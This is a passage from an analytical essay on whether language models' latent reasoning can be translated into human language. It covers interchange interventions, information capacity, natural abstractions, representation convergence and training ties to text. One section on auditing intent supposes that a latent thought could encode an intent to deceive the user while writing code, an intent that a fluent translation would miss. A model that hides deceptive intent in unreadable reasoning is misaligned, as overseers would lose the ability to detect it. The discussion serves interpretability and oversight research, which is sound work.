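A constructive abstraction is therefore a lossy summary that has also passed causal tests. Geiger and colleagues illustrate these tests with a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or both differ, and "false" otherwise. The proposed explanation is that the network computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, the network outputs "false". The test is to run the network on a square and a triangle followed by two triangles, copy the values of the neurons thought to hold the result for the first pair, and insert them into the original run. If the explanation is right, the output should change to "true", because both pairs are now treated as different. The share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction is called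 interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues built this network by hand to follow the explanation, and its accuracy is 100%.

Work on latent reasoning has also started to distinguish reading from causal testing. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a separate decoder that can turn a model's latent thoughts into written steps. On about half the questions, the decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in the right order, which supports calling it a summary. Another test used pairs of problems that differ in one intermediate value, and checked whether the answer followed the value in the decoded text. The answer followed that value far more often than in the comparison models.

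### Counting bits

One common argument that text can't carry as much information as latent reasoning rests on the size gap between a hidden state and a token, which is large in GPT-2 as well as in Huginn. One token out of GPT-2's 50,257 carries at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits, while the hidden state of GPT-2 Small takes up 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits of storage, or 787 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) does the same calculation for a state of 2,560 numbers and finds a ratio of about 2,700. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post that applies the argument to GPT-2, warns of many reasons to expect the ratio not to hold in practice. But it also suggests that most latent thoughts may have no natural-language encoding that is both compact and faithful.

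The calculation shows that a state may not fit into one token, but it doesn't show that the state can't fit into language. A text of 787 tokens, a page or so, could carry as many bits as the whole state. *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that a model loses the alternatives and their probabilities when it samples a single token, but a sentence can include both, like the one with the percentages for Carmen's crosswords.

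Storage also overstates content, because many settings of the 768 numbers never occur and later layers can't distinguish values that are very close together. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a better formula for the capacity of $m$ vectors,

$$C = m\, d_{\mathrm{eff}} \log_2 B,$$

which counts only the effective coordinates $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ and the number $B$ of values that can be told apart on each. If GPT-2 had 100 effective coordinates with eight distinguishable values each, one state could carry 300 bits, or about 19 tokens' worth. (Those two numbers are invented for illustration.) Even this is an upper limit, because it assumes that every combination of values can occur.

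Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a model can recover from one vector. They froze the model, placed a vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768 numbers like those of GPT-2 Small, reproduced up to 80 tokens of text from books. The vector supplied about 400 bits of the information needed, and the model's general knowledge of English supplied the rest. With random words, the vector supplied about 500 bits. These amounts are 3 to 4% of the vector's nominal storage, and 25 to 32 GPT-2 tokens could carry as much. The much larger Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,568 tokens and about 4,900 bits.

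The model can recite some of this stored content but can't use it for anything else. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but required perfect reconstruction, and a Llama-3.1-8B vector still held 1,438 tokens on average. They then placed such vectors before ordinary test questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped even when the original text was also present, and performance collapsed almost completely when models had to write out their answers. They conclude that a vector can force a model to recite a text without giving it content it can reason with.

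These experiments remove the main reason for thinking that a 768-number state must hold hundreds of times more than a sentence could. They don't measure what a latent thought contains, however. Kuratov and colleagues tuned their vectors from outside only to store text, whereas a latent thought only has to help with the next steps, and the model might never be able to recite some of what it holds as text.

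### Why "expressible" needs a length limit and a reader

Any vector can be written out exactly as text. A 16-bit number takes four hexadecimal digits, so GPT-2's entire hidden state takes 3,072 characters, again about a page. If the network runs at 16 bits, a short program can turn the page back into exactly the same vector, so the page is a faithful paraphrase under any list of changes. If this counts as expressing a thought in language, the claim that latent reasoning is expressible is trivially true, because the same method works for every vector in every network, including one that carries an alien abstraction.

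A limit on length rules out the page of digits, but it isn't enough. The toy case has only 64 distinguishable latent thoughts, so one could number them and write "state 39". A program with the list can rebuild the vector from that label, but a person learns nothing from it. Requiring that a person understand the text isn't enough either, because a clear text can still be too long for anyone to use. A claim that a latent thought is expressible should therefore name a maximum length and a reader. The reader, a person who takes the place of $r$, should be able to predict from the text alone what the model will do, including when the question changes.

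Readable text is much longer than the minimum needed to encode its information. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) compares the two lengths for the notes that an AI agent keeps about its situation. On one benchmark, the theoretical minimum was 110 to 281 bits, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. Wording that a model could read reliably took about 20 tokens per item in the notes. A compact code halved that, but the model made more mistakes reading it. By this standard, a few hundred bits of latent thought could easily need several paragraphs.

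Programs that read vectors need limits as well. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, such mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% on untrained, randomly initialised networks. Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, avoids the problem but may miss content that a network stores in a more complicated form, a concern that Geiger and colleagues share. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be, so a match between a network and an algorithm means little unless the researchers also report how the same mapping does on an untrained network.

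Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an interpretation loses information by definition, since it approximates the model's reasoning, and they call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". The page of digits is a counterexample if their claim is taken literally, though nobody would call it an interpretation. Their pessimism about perfect fidelity is reasonable when an explanation has a length limit and a human reader. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. The definition of paraphrase allows for this by including a tolerance and a list of changes.

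### Several shapes rotated in parallel

In a forum debate about whether people could always translate latent reasoning, one sceptic asked how anyone would describe in words the rotation of several shapes at once. The example is intuitively compelling because people seem to rotate shapes in their heads without using words.

Behavioural equivalence is easy to achieve here. Suppose the task is to say whether a triangle, a square and an L-shape overlap after each has turned by some angle. Text reasoning can list the corners of each shape and apply

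$$(x, y) \mapsto (x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta).$$

A triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise about the origin, moves to (0, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The text rotates the shapes one at a time and the network rotates them all at once, but this affects only the time taken, because no shape's rotation depends on the others. If the shapes did affect each other's motion, the text could list all their positions at one moment, then all their positions at the next.

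A lossy summary is easier still. "The triangle is making a quarter turn anticlockwise while the square turns the other way" is true but leaves out a lot. Whether a short faithful paraphrase exists depends on what the network keeps. If its vector holds each shape's type, centre, size and angle, one sentence per shape is enough. If later layers use the exact outline of three crumpled pieces of paper, the paraphrase needs hundreds of coordinates, and a reader would have to draw the shapes to understand them.

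Another participant in the debate suggested having a model that can produce images draw the shapes so that people could look at them. That would make the content clear, but a picture isn't language, and researchers would still need a causal test to show that later steps use what the picture shows. The example doesn't support the view that models reason in alien abstractions, because shape, angle and rotation are all human concepts. Paraphrasing the reasoning in words would, at worst, take a lot of text.

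Language models perform something like parallel rotation. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents numbers as positions on several circles and adds them on every circle at once. For 6 + 8, the circle with ten positions gives 4, the circle with five also gives 4, and the circle with two gives 0. Together with a larger circle, these results identify 14. The explanation takes only a few sentences, and when the researchers moved the model's state around the circles, its answers changed as predicted. But they had to make the circles many times larger than normal, and they call their account incomplete. The explanation is therefore a summary with some causal support, and well short of a paraphrase.

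### Which standard for which purpose

Someone checking a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. If the model can write out an argument in which every step is valid, the conclusion holds, even if its latent reasoning took a completely different route. For example, whether Carmen's sudokus took 40 minutes doesn't depend on how the network multiplied 8 by 5. Behavioural equivalence is enough to make such an argument worth asking for, and the checker can then verify the text directly.

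The standard needed to predict a model's behaviour depends on where the predictions have to hold. Text reasoning that has matched the model's answers so far will probably keep matching them on similar problems. Predictions about new kinds of problems are riskier. In the toy case, someone who had only seen questions with $c = 0$ would confidently predict 70 and be wrong when $c = 1$. A summary that has passed causal tests on altered inputs is a much better guide, and it only has to include whatever affects the behaviour in question.

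Auditing intent is the most demanding of these purposes. *Reflections on Neuralese* considers a translator trained to recover the request that led to a latent thought. One latent thought might mean that the model will implement some code faithfully, and another that it will deceive the user while implementing it. If the user had asked for secure code, the translator would render both as "Please write me secure code", which describes the request accurately but is useless for auditing intent. Preserving most of the information doesn't prevent this, because the difference between honest and deceptive intent could be a single bit. A summary of a 400-bit latent thought could keep 99.75% of the information and omit that bit.

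Behavioural equivalence does not help an auditor if a deceptive model acts honestly on every problem in the test set. A faithful paraphrase would be enough if the list of changes included the circumstances in which the model would act differently, and if the auditor understood the text. Without such a paraphrase, the auditor needs a summary that reliably preserves the property at issue, and evidence from causal tests that it does. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which looks for misaligned reasoning in continuous-thought models, describes latent thoughts as having "no inherent textual interpretation". For an auditor, this means that any translation is a hypothesis about the network and needs to be tested, however fluent it is.

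## The argument that different learners converge on the same concepts

It would be easier to trust translations of latent thoughts if there were a general reason to expect that translations exist. One proposed reason is that the world itself favours certain concepts. Anything that learns to predict the world well would then end up with them, whether or not it reasons in words. Applied to latent reasoning, the argument runs:

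1. The world has compact summaries that any efficient learner will find.
2. Language models find them.
3. People have found them too, and use them as their ordinary concepts.
4. Therefore, a model that reasons without writing tokens will still reason with human concepts.

Some evidence supports each premise, though less than supporters sometimes suggest. The bigger problem is that the conclusion also requires an assumption about how models solve problems.

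### Summaries of the world

The first premise comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. In the forum post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he claims that for most systems, the information that matters far from the system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. A car contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms, but a pedestrian deciding whether to cross the road needs only its position, speed and direction. Wentworth hypothesizes that such summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

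*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates this empirical claim from the mathematics meant to describe it. The distinction is useful because learners could converge even if the current mathematics is wrong. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) present a more recent version of the mathematics in *Natural Latents*, which defines a "natural latent". A latent here is any variable that a learner posits to explain its observations, such as the bias of a coin. It is part of a model of the world and need not be a latent thought.

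Divide the observations into parts $X_1, \ldots, X_n$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over those parts if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{mediation:} \quad P(X_1, \ldots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{j} P(X_j \mid \Lambda),$$

$$\text{redundancy:} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Mediation means the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means any single part is enough to recover $\Lambda$. The quantity $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$ is the number of bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ left after seeing $X_j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

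For example, the parts could be two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Temperature is then a natural latent over the two regions. It is redundant because a measurement of either region gives it very precisely. It also mediates because, once we know the temperature, we learn practically nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

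Many useful variables fail one of the conditions. The heights of two brothers are correlated, and their parents' genes and the food at home might explain why. But nobody could work out the genes and the food from one brother's height, so that explanation fails the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each of them fully determines. This condition is demanding, and they expect most interesting cases to meet it only approximately. The theorem doesn't establish how often even the approximate condition holds in the world, which is an empirical question.

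### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's. The value of Bob's latent then determines the value of Alice's, however strange the rest of his model is.

The exact case has a short proof. Redundancy lets us compute Alice's latent from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two results always agree. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two results are too. Two quantities that always agree can be independent only if neither of them varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

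The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The majority side, meaning the side that comes up more often, is almost always the same in both batches, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

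They also prove a converse, that Alice's latent must be natural if it is to be guaranteed recoverable from every latent Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from either one.

The theorem guarantees that a natural human concept can be found in the machine's model, but it doesn't rule out alien abstractions, because the machine may also have concepts that people lack. Suppose Alice is a person who explains the gas by its temperature, and Bob is a machine whose latent is the temperature together with the exact position of one molecule. Bob's latent still mediates between the parts of the gas. The theorem lets us recover the temperature from Bob's latent, but it doesn't let us recover the molecule's position from the temperature. To show that a machine's concept can be computed from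 ours, we would need to know that the machine's latent is natural and that people have a latent that mediates between the same parts.

Even then, the theorem sets no limit on how long or complicated the function that connects the two latents may be.

A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones and argues that competing scientific schools are evidence against uniqueness. Wentworth and Lorell have a partial answer, because any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. But learners who divide the world into different parts, or predict different things about it, may still form different concepts.

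### Measuring agreement between models

It is hard to test directly whether language models find such summaries, so researchers usually test whether different models agree. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

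They compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model turns each image into a vector and a language model does the same for each caption. The two kinds of vector have nothing in common number by number, but one can ask whether they put the same items close together. For each item $i$, Huh and colleagues listed its ten nearest neighbours among the images, $N_{\mathrm{img}}(i)$, and its ten nearest among the captions, $N_{\mathrm{text}}(i)$. The score is the average overlap,

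$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\mathrm{img}}(i) \cap N_{\mathrm{text}}(i)|}{k}, \qquad n = 1024,\; k = 10.$$

They computed it for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest value.

Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also agreed more with language models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Unrelated vectors would score about 0.01 on a single pair of layers, so the agreement is more than chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference between the models. Missing information explains some of the gap, since agreement rose when longer captions described more of each image.

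Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's vectors over all the tokens in a caption. The vector at the last token alone gave no strong sign of alignment, although it did almost as well as the average when a prompt asked the model to say what the image showed. A latent thought is also a vector at a single position, and no such prompt precedes it, so the agreement they report may not hold for latent thoughts.

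"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks should come closer to the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. But the paper excludes special-purpose systems, which may work better with shortcuts that don't reflect reality. Coconut and CODI start from general language models, but their latent thoughts are trained on narrow sets of problems. This makes them similar to the excluded systems, so the argument may not apply to them.

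### Recalibrating the measures

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger models can look more similar by chance. Several standard measures give unrelated vectors a higher score when the vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of samples. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match among them is more likely to score high by chance.

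Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that the images have the wrong partners, and then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they find the score $\tau$ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$ so that chance counts as zero:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

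The effect of the correction depends on the measure. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each pair of items is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. The correction reduced its correlation with language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The overlap between nearest neighbours, which Huh and colleagues used for their main result, still had a correlation of about 0.85 afterwards. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

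You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this understates the agreement. CKA covers the whole collection but also depends on exact similarities, so a low score could mean that models disagree about the collection's overall structure or only about exact similarities. For each model, they connected all 1,024 items into a single network with the shortest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to grow with model size after correction. They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. At a setting where a 1% mismatch cuts a link's weight to about 0.37, less than 6% of the original agreement remained. Some drop is inevitable with a stricter test, but the growth with model size also flattened out. Models seem to agree fairly broadly about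 which items are related, but much less about how closely.

Small test sets can also exaggerate how closely models agree. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to millions and found that the overlap between models' nearest neighbours fell when the number of neighbours compared was small and fixed. The overlap stayed stable when that number was set at 1% of the collection. A vision model and a language model may therefore both place a picture of a ketch among the boats but differ in which boats they place closest to it. Using newer models, the study also found that agreement levels off as language models get stronger, which fits poorly with a hypothesis that predicts continuing convergence.

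This kind of coarse agreement would help an auditor only partly. It might reveal that a latent thought concerns a length of time, but it wouldn't show whether the thought is closer to 30 minutes or 40, and the model's answer can depend on that.

Similarity scores also don't determine what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen on dark nights, it might represent "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow on a dark night". Two models could share that state and get a perfect similarity score under either reading. Deciding between the readings requires looking at how each model uses the state.

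### Translating without a dictionary

The strongest evidence of shared structure comes from models that all process text. Embedding models, often used in search engines, turn a passage into one vector, and two such models can give the same passage completely different vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program called vec2vec to translate between two models' vectors. They used vectors for one million passages from one model and vectors for a million different passages from the other, so the training data never included both models' vectors for the same passage.

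Vec2vec maps both kinds of vector into a shared space and back out again. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which pushes the translations towards the overall distribution of the target model's vectors. That alone could match the wrong passages to each other, so Jha and colleagues also required that a vector translated there and back return to where it started, and that passages close together before translation stay close together afterwards.

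They tested each translation by checking whether the right vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates. For GTE and GTR, two embedding models built on different underlying networks, the untranslated vectors were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect match). Translation raised this to 0.75, and the nearest candidate was the right one 91% of the time. For the best pairs of models, the similarity reached 0.92 and the nearest candidate was always the right one.

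Outside these conditions, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% on medical records, depending on the pair of models, and from 0% to 72% with CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and chose the best result.

This is still a remarkable result. Davidson doubted that anyone could recognise a language they could not translate, and vec2vec starts with something close to an unknown language and finds a translation from its overall shape. The translation also preserves content. An existing program reconstructed text from the translated vectors of 50 company emails, and for some pairs of models this text revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails.

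Success with embeddings is only indirect evidence about latent thoughts. Embedding models are all trained to put passages with similar meanings close together, and Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. Latent thoughts are trained to lead to the right answer, and nothing in that training requires two problems with similar meanings to produce similar latent thoughts.

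### Have people found the same summaries?

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning among all possible ones, so babies must already have a short list of candidates. Huh and colleagues report that language models trained only on text arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, and that counting which colours appear near each other in photographs gives a similar arrangement.

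Both findings fit the idea that people and machines discover the same structure in the world, but the models could also have picked up human concepts from text people wrote and photographs people took. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a further bias, since researchers often set out to build systems that reason like humans. Comparisons with brains don't settle the matter. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the extent of the match between artificial and biological networks as controversial, and *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong claims of universality.

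Under either explanation, a model trained on human text would learn human concepts. For a model that learns mostly from other data, only the discovery explanation gives a reason to expect human concepts.

The third premise also assumes that people have already found these summaries. Gases had temperatures long before anyone had a thermometer or a clear concept of temperature. A model might likewise find a natural latent that nobody has noticed yet. People might learn it as they learned about temperature, so it wouldn't be an alien abstraction, but it would be hard to recognise inside a latent thought because we would have no word for it.

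### From representing a problem to solving it

Even if all three premises are true, a model might represent the world in human terms but solve problems using quantities that no person would use. Carmen's three crosswords took 10 minutes each and her eight sudokus took 5 minutes each, so the schoolchild adds 30 and 40 to get 70 minutes. Another solver could count in five-minute units, with two for each crossword and one for each sudoku, which gives 3 × 2 + 8 = 14 units, and 14 × 5 = 70 minutes. The two solvers could represent crosswords, sudokus and minutes identically and still share no intermediate results.

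Natural latents give no reason to prefer the schoolchild's route. If the two parts of the problem are the number of crosswords and the time each one took, the 30 can't be recovered from either the 3 or the 10 alone, so it fails the redundancy condition. The time Carmen spent on crosswords might be a natural latent over other parts of the world, such as a stopwatch and an entry in her diary. That would explain why the concept is useful, but not why a solver would have to calculate it to reach 70.

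Counting in fives is easy to follow and uses only human concepts. Longer procedures are a concern when they create variables with no role outside the procedure. Such variables don't summarise anything in the world, so the pressure to model the world well doesn't directly shape them.

There is some evidence that models can share concepts but process them differently. *What, Where, and How* (2026) examines models of computer code and finds that the concepts with dedicated circuitry vary by task but carry over from one model to another. Where the models process those concepts, and how the circuits build up over the layers, varies by model. The study concludes that universality is "a property of content, not of computational organisation". It tests only two models, each on the same two languages, so the result is suggestive and may not hold generally.

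Networks can also share an algorithm but differ in their representations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews experiments in which networks learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The networks consistently used the same algorithm, but the particular representations they learned varied with the random starting point. In modular addition, such as adding hours on a clock face, small changes in training could produce different algorithms, known as "Clock" and "Pizza". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls agreement in algorithms "weak universality" and agreement in representations "strong universality". The usual evidence for the second premise concerns representations, but the conclusion about latent reasoning also requires agreement in the steps.

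### What defenders can say

One response is that the algorithms differ less than they seem to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with different circuits for modular addition implement the same abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that, under certain conditions on the learned embeddings, networks once thought to use completely separate circuits have equivalent geometry. These results weaken what had been the standard counterexample to universality. But agreement is easier to find in more abstract descriptions, so this response supports universality only if the shared description also passes causal tests.

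A better reply starts from a solver's limited working space. Suppose a solver reads about the crosswords first and must carry forward enough information to get the right total whatever comes next. If the sudokus take $b$ minutes, the answer is $30 + b$. The solver has to distinguish 30 minutes from 40, but it doesn't need to remember whether the 30 came from 3 × 10 or 5 × 6. The smallest sufficient state is therefore some encoding of the number 30. This holds for any method of calculation, and the summary concerns the problem itself, even though it wasn't redundant in the earlier test.

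Wentworth and Lorell similarly expect systems with limited bandwidth to use natural latents as intermediate steps, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts it summarizes. They offer this as an intuition, without proof. Defenders can extend the idea to any problem that divides into loosely connected parts. Each connection will have a compact summary, and a model that has to solve many such problems can save effort by reusing the same kinds of summary. This idea would also explain why 30 and 40 appear in the latent thoughts of GPT-2 Small, although the model's training on written equations explains that just as well.

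I think this is the best case for convergence in reasoning, as opposed to convergence in perception.

This argument depends on a tight bottleneck, which continuous-thought models don't have. Each latent thought can attend to the whole question and to every earlier thought, so a model can look up the 3 and the 10 again whenever it needs them. The vectors also have spare capacity, as Kuratov and colleagues recovered about 400 bits from a vector of GPT-2 Small's size. Such a model therefore doesn't have to combine the two numbers into 30 before it moves on.

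The reply also assumes that a model would divide a problem where a person would. Carmen's weekend divides into crosswords and sudokus, but a model working on a hard problem might divide it in places where no person would, and its summaries at those points could be unfamiliar. The bottleneck argument can still be tested. If it is right, narrowing the latent thoughts and restricting what each one can attend to should make familiar intermediate results more common, and relaxing those limits should make them rarer.

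## How training ties latent steps to human text, and how the tie can loosen

A language model may compute the schoolchild's 30 and 40 because it learned from people who did, even if nothing about the world favours those steps. According to this argument from inheritance, latent steps use human concepts because training put them there, so their presence is not evidence that every solver would use them. Training does this through four ties: the model first learned from human text, its latent steps replaced steps that people or other models had written, the same weights process words and latent thoughts, and the reasoning has to end in words.

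Each tie depends on a decision that a developer could make differently, so the argument covers only models trained in certain ways.

### Four ties and how to cut them

Coconut and CODI start from models such as GPT-2 that can already predict human text and have features for numbers and durations. Training on word problems can presumably reuse those features more easily than build replacements. To remove this tie to human text, a developer would have to train a network from scratch on other data, such as games or simulations. Very long training after pretraining might also gradually remove it, though nobody knows how long that would take. Pretraining doesn't restrict a model to human concepts, either. Predicting text may require some features that no reader would recognise, and the model's latent steps could inherit those too.

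Training on written solutions is the tie to human text most specific to latent reasoning. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using these solutions. Trajectory supervision makes the sequence of latent states follow the order of the written chain. Space supervision requires that a decoder can recover the text of a step from the matching state. A developer who trains only on questions and final answers uses neither, so nothing directly guarantees that the states correspond to meaningful steps. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way, it did no better than when it answered immediately. At that size, training without written solutions seems to produce useless latent steps rather than alien abstractions.

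The third tie is that the same layers handle both tokens and latent thoughts. A latent thought enters the network where a word's embedding would, so those layers must be able to process it. Giving the latent steps their own network would remove this tie. Even with shared layers, the tie is weaker than it looks, because the same layers can process different inputs very differently, as they do with French and Python, and a special token often marks the start of latent mode.

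Finally, the model has to answer in words. This requirement is weak if the answer is "70" and much stronger if the answer is a page of explanation. A developer can remove it by having the model output actions, such as robot arm movements, or weaken it by allowing thousands of latent steps before the first word.

Even when its latent steps are no longer tied to human text, a model will stop using human concepts only if others work better, or if many alternatives work equally well and training drifts among them.

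### Losing the rounding

Writing out a reasoning step also removes small errors in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state should stand for 30 minutes but is 2% off. If the model writes "30", its next input is exactly the embedding of "30", and the error disappears. A latent step passes the error on. If each later step multiplied the error by 1.5 (an invented figure), it would reach about 15% after five steps. Training can teach a model to shrink such errors, but nothing rounds them off automatically. Nothing keeps a latent thought near the vectors the model processed in pretraining, either.

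In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 with Coconut and gradually raised the number of latent steps, using two latent thoughts for each step. Accuracy generally improved up to four steps. At five, training became unstable, and in the worst case accuracy fell to 12.5%, below the 19.1% GPT-2 scored when it answered without reasoning.

They then measured the average distance between pairs of latent thoughts and the average distance from a latent thought to the mean of the vocabulary's word embeddings.

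| Model | Between latent thoughts | To the mean word embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| 2 steps | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| 4 steps | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| 5 steps, normal | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| 5 steps, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| 5 steps, with SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

In the failed model, the latent thoughts had become nearly identical. Projecting them onto the vocabulary gave mostly numbers, and operators such as plus and minus had almost disappeared. For Carmen's puzzles, that would be like having the numbers 3, 10, 5 and 8 without the operations needed to combine them.

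Wei and colleagues also conclude that the failed thoughts drifted away from the region of word vectors, but the evidence for this is weaker. The one-step model's distance from the mean word vector is 36.20, almost as large as the failed model's, and it hadn't collapsed. Distance from the mean is also a crude measure, since a vector can be far from the mean and still very close to the vector for "30". Even if the thoughts did drift, an alien abstraction would have to help the model, and these vectors helped very little.

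Their remedy, SIM-CoT, strengthens the tie to written steps. During training, a second network (the decoder) receives one latent thought $z_k$ and has to write out the corresponding step $s_k$. The model itself still has to produce the answer $a$ to the question $x$. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\mathrm{step}} \sum_{k} \log p_{\phi}(s_k \mid z_k) \; - \; \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}} \log p_{\theta}(a \mid x, z_{1:K}),$$

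where $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights, $\theta$ for the model's, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. For Carmen's puzzles, the first latent thought must let the decoder write "10 × 3 = 30". After training, Wei and colleagues throw the decoder away, so the model runs as fast as before.

With GPT-2, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% for written reasoning. Training also stayed stable with more latent steps. SIM-CoT improved CODI much less, from 42.0% to 42.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised CODI's accuracy from 61.1% to 64.1%, still below the 71.7% for written reasoning.

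Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to too little supervision of individual steps. This can't be the full explanation, because their table includes a five-step model that trained normally without the decoder. Weak supervision seems to allow the collapse without always causing it, and other ways of keeping the thoughts distinct might also work. The result still supports the inheritance argument, because it gives developers a practical reason to keep latent steps close to human ones. But the decoder guarantees only that the written step can be recovered from the vector. The vector may also hold other information, and later steps may use it.

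### Loops with no written steps to copy

Looped models lack the second tie from the start. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a counterpart to Huginn trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Its two versions have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their whole stack of layers up to four times per token. Like Huginn, Ouro learned from ordinary text, which contains a vast amount of human reasoning but no steps matched to loops.

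Geiping and colleagues train Huginn by scoring only the prediction it makes after its final loop, and they send the training signal back through at most the last eight loops. They hope such a model will capture kinds of thinking that "defy verbalization", such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. Since people have both, a model that succeeded would have human concepts without words for them, some of which could perhaps be taught only by example.

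Ouro's training keeps a closer link to words. It reads out a next-token prediction after every loop and grades each one. For a single token, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t)\, \ell^{(t)} \; - \; \beta H(p),$$

where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the penalty for the prediction after loop $t$, and $p(t)$ is the probability that the model would stop there. A loop with $p(t)$ near zero would escape grading. The entropy $H(p)$ is high when the probability is spread over all four loops, so the second term (with strength $\beta$) works against this. Zhu and colleagues added it to stop the model from always choosing the deepest loop, but it also keeps every loop answerable to human text.

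Predicting the next word is a much looser requirement than writing down a step. Given "Altogether, Carmen's puzzles took", the second loop has to make a plausible number of minutes likely, which it can do whether or not it has worked out 30 as a separate quantity.

### Rewarding only the answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The reward can depend only on the answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. In principle, this is the weakest tie to human text, because the model needs no human solutions, even as starting examples.

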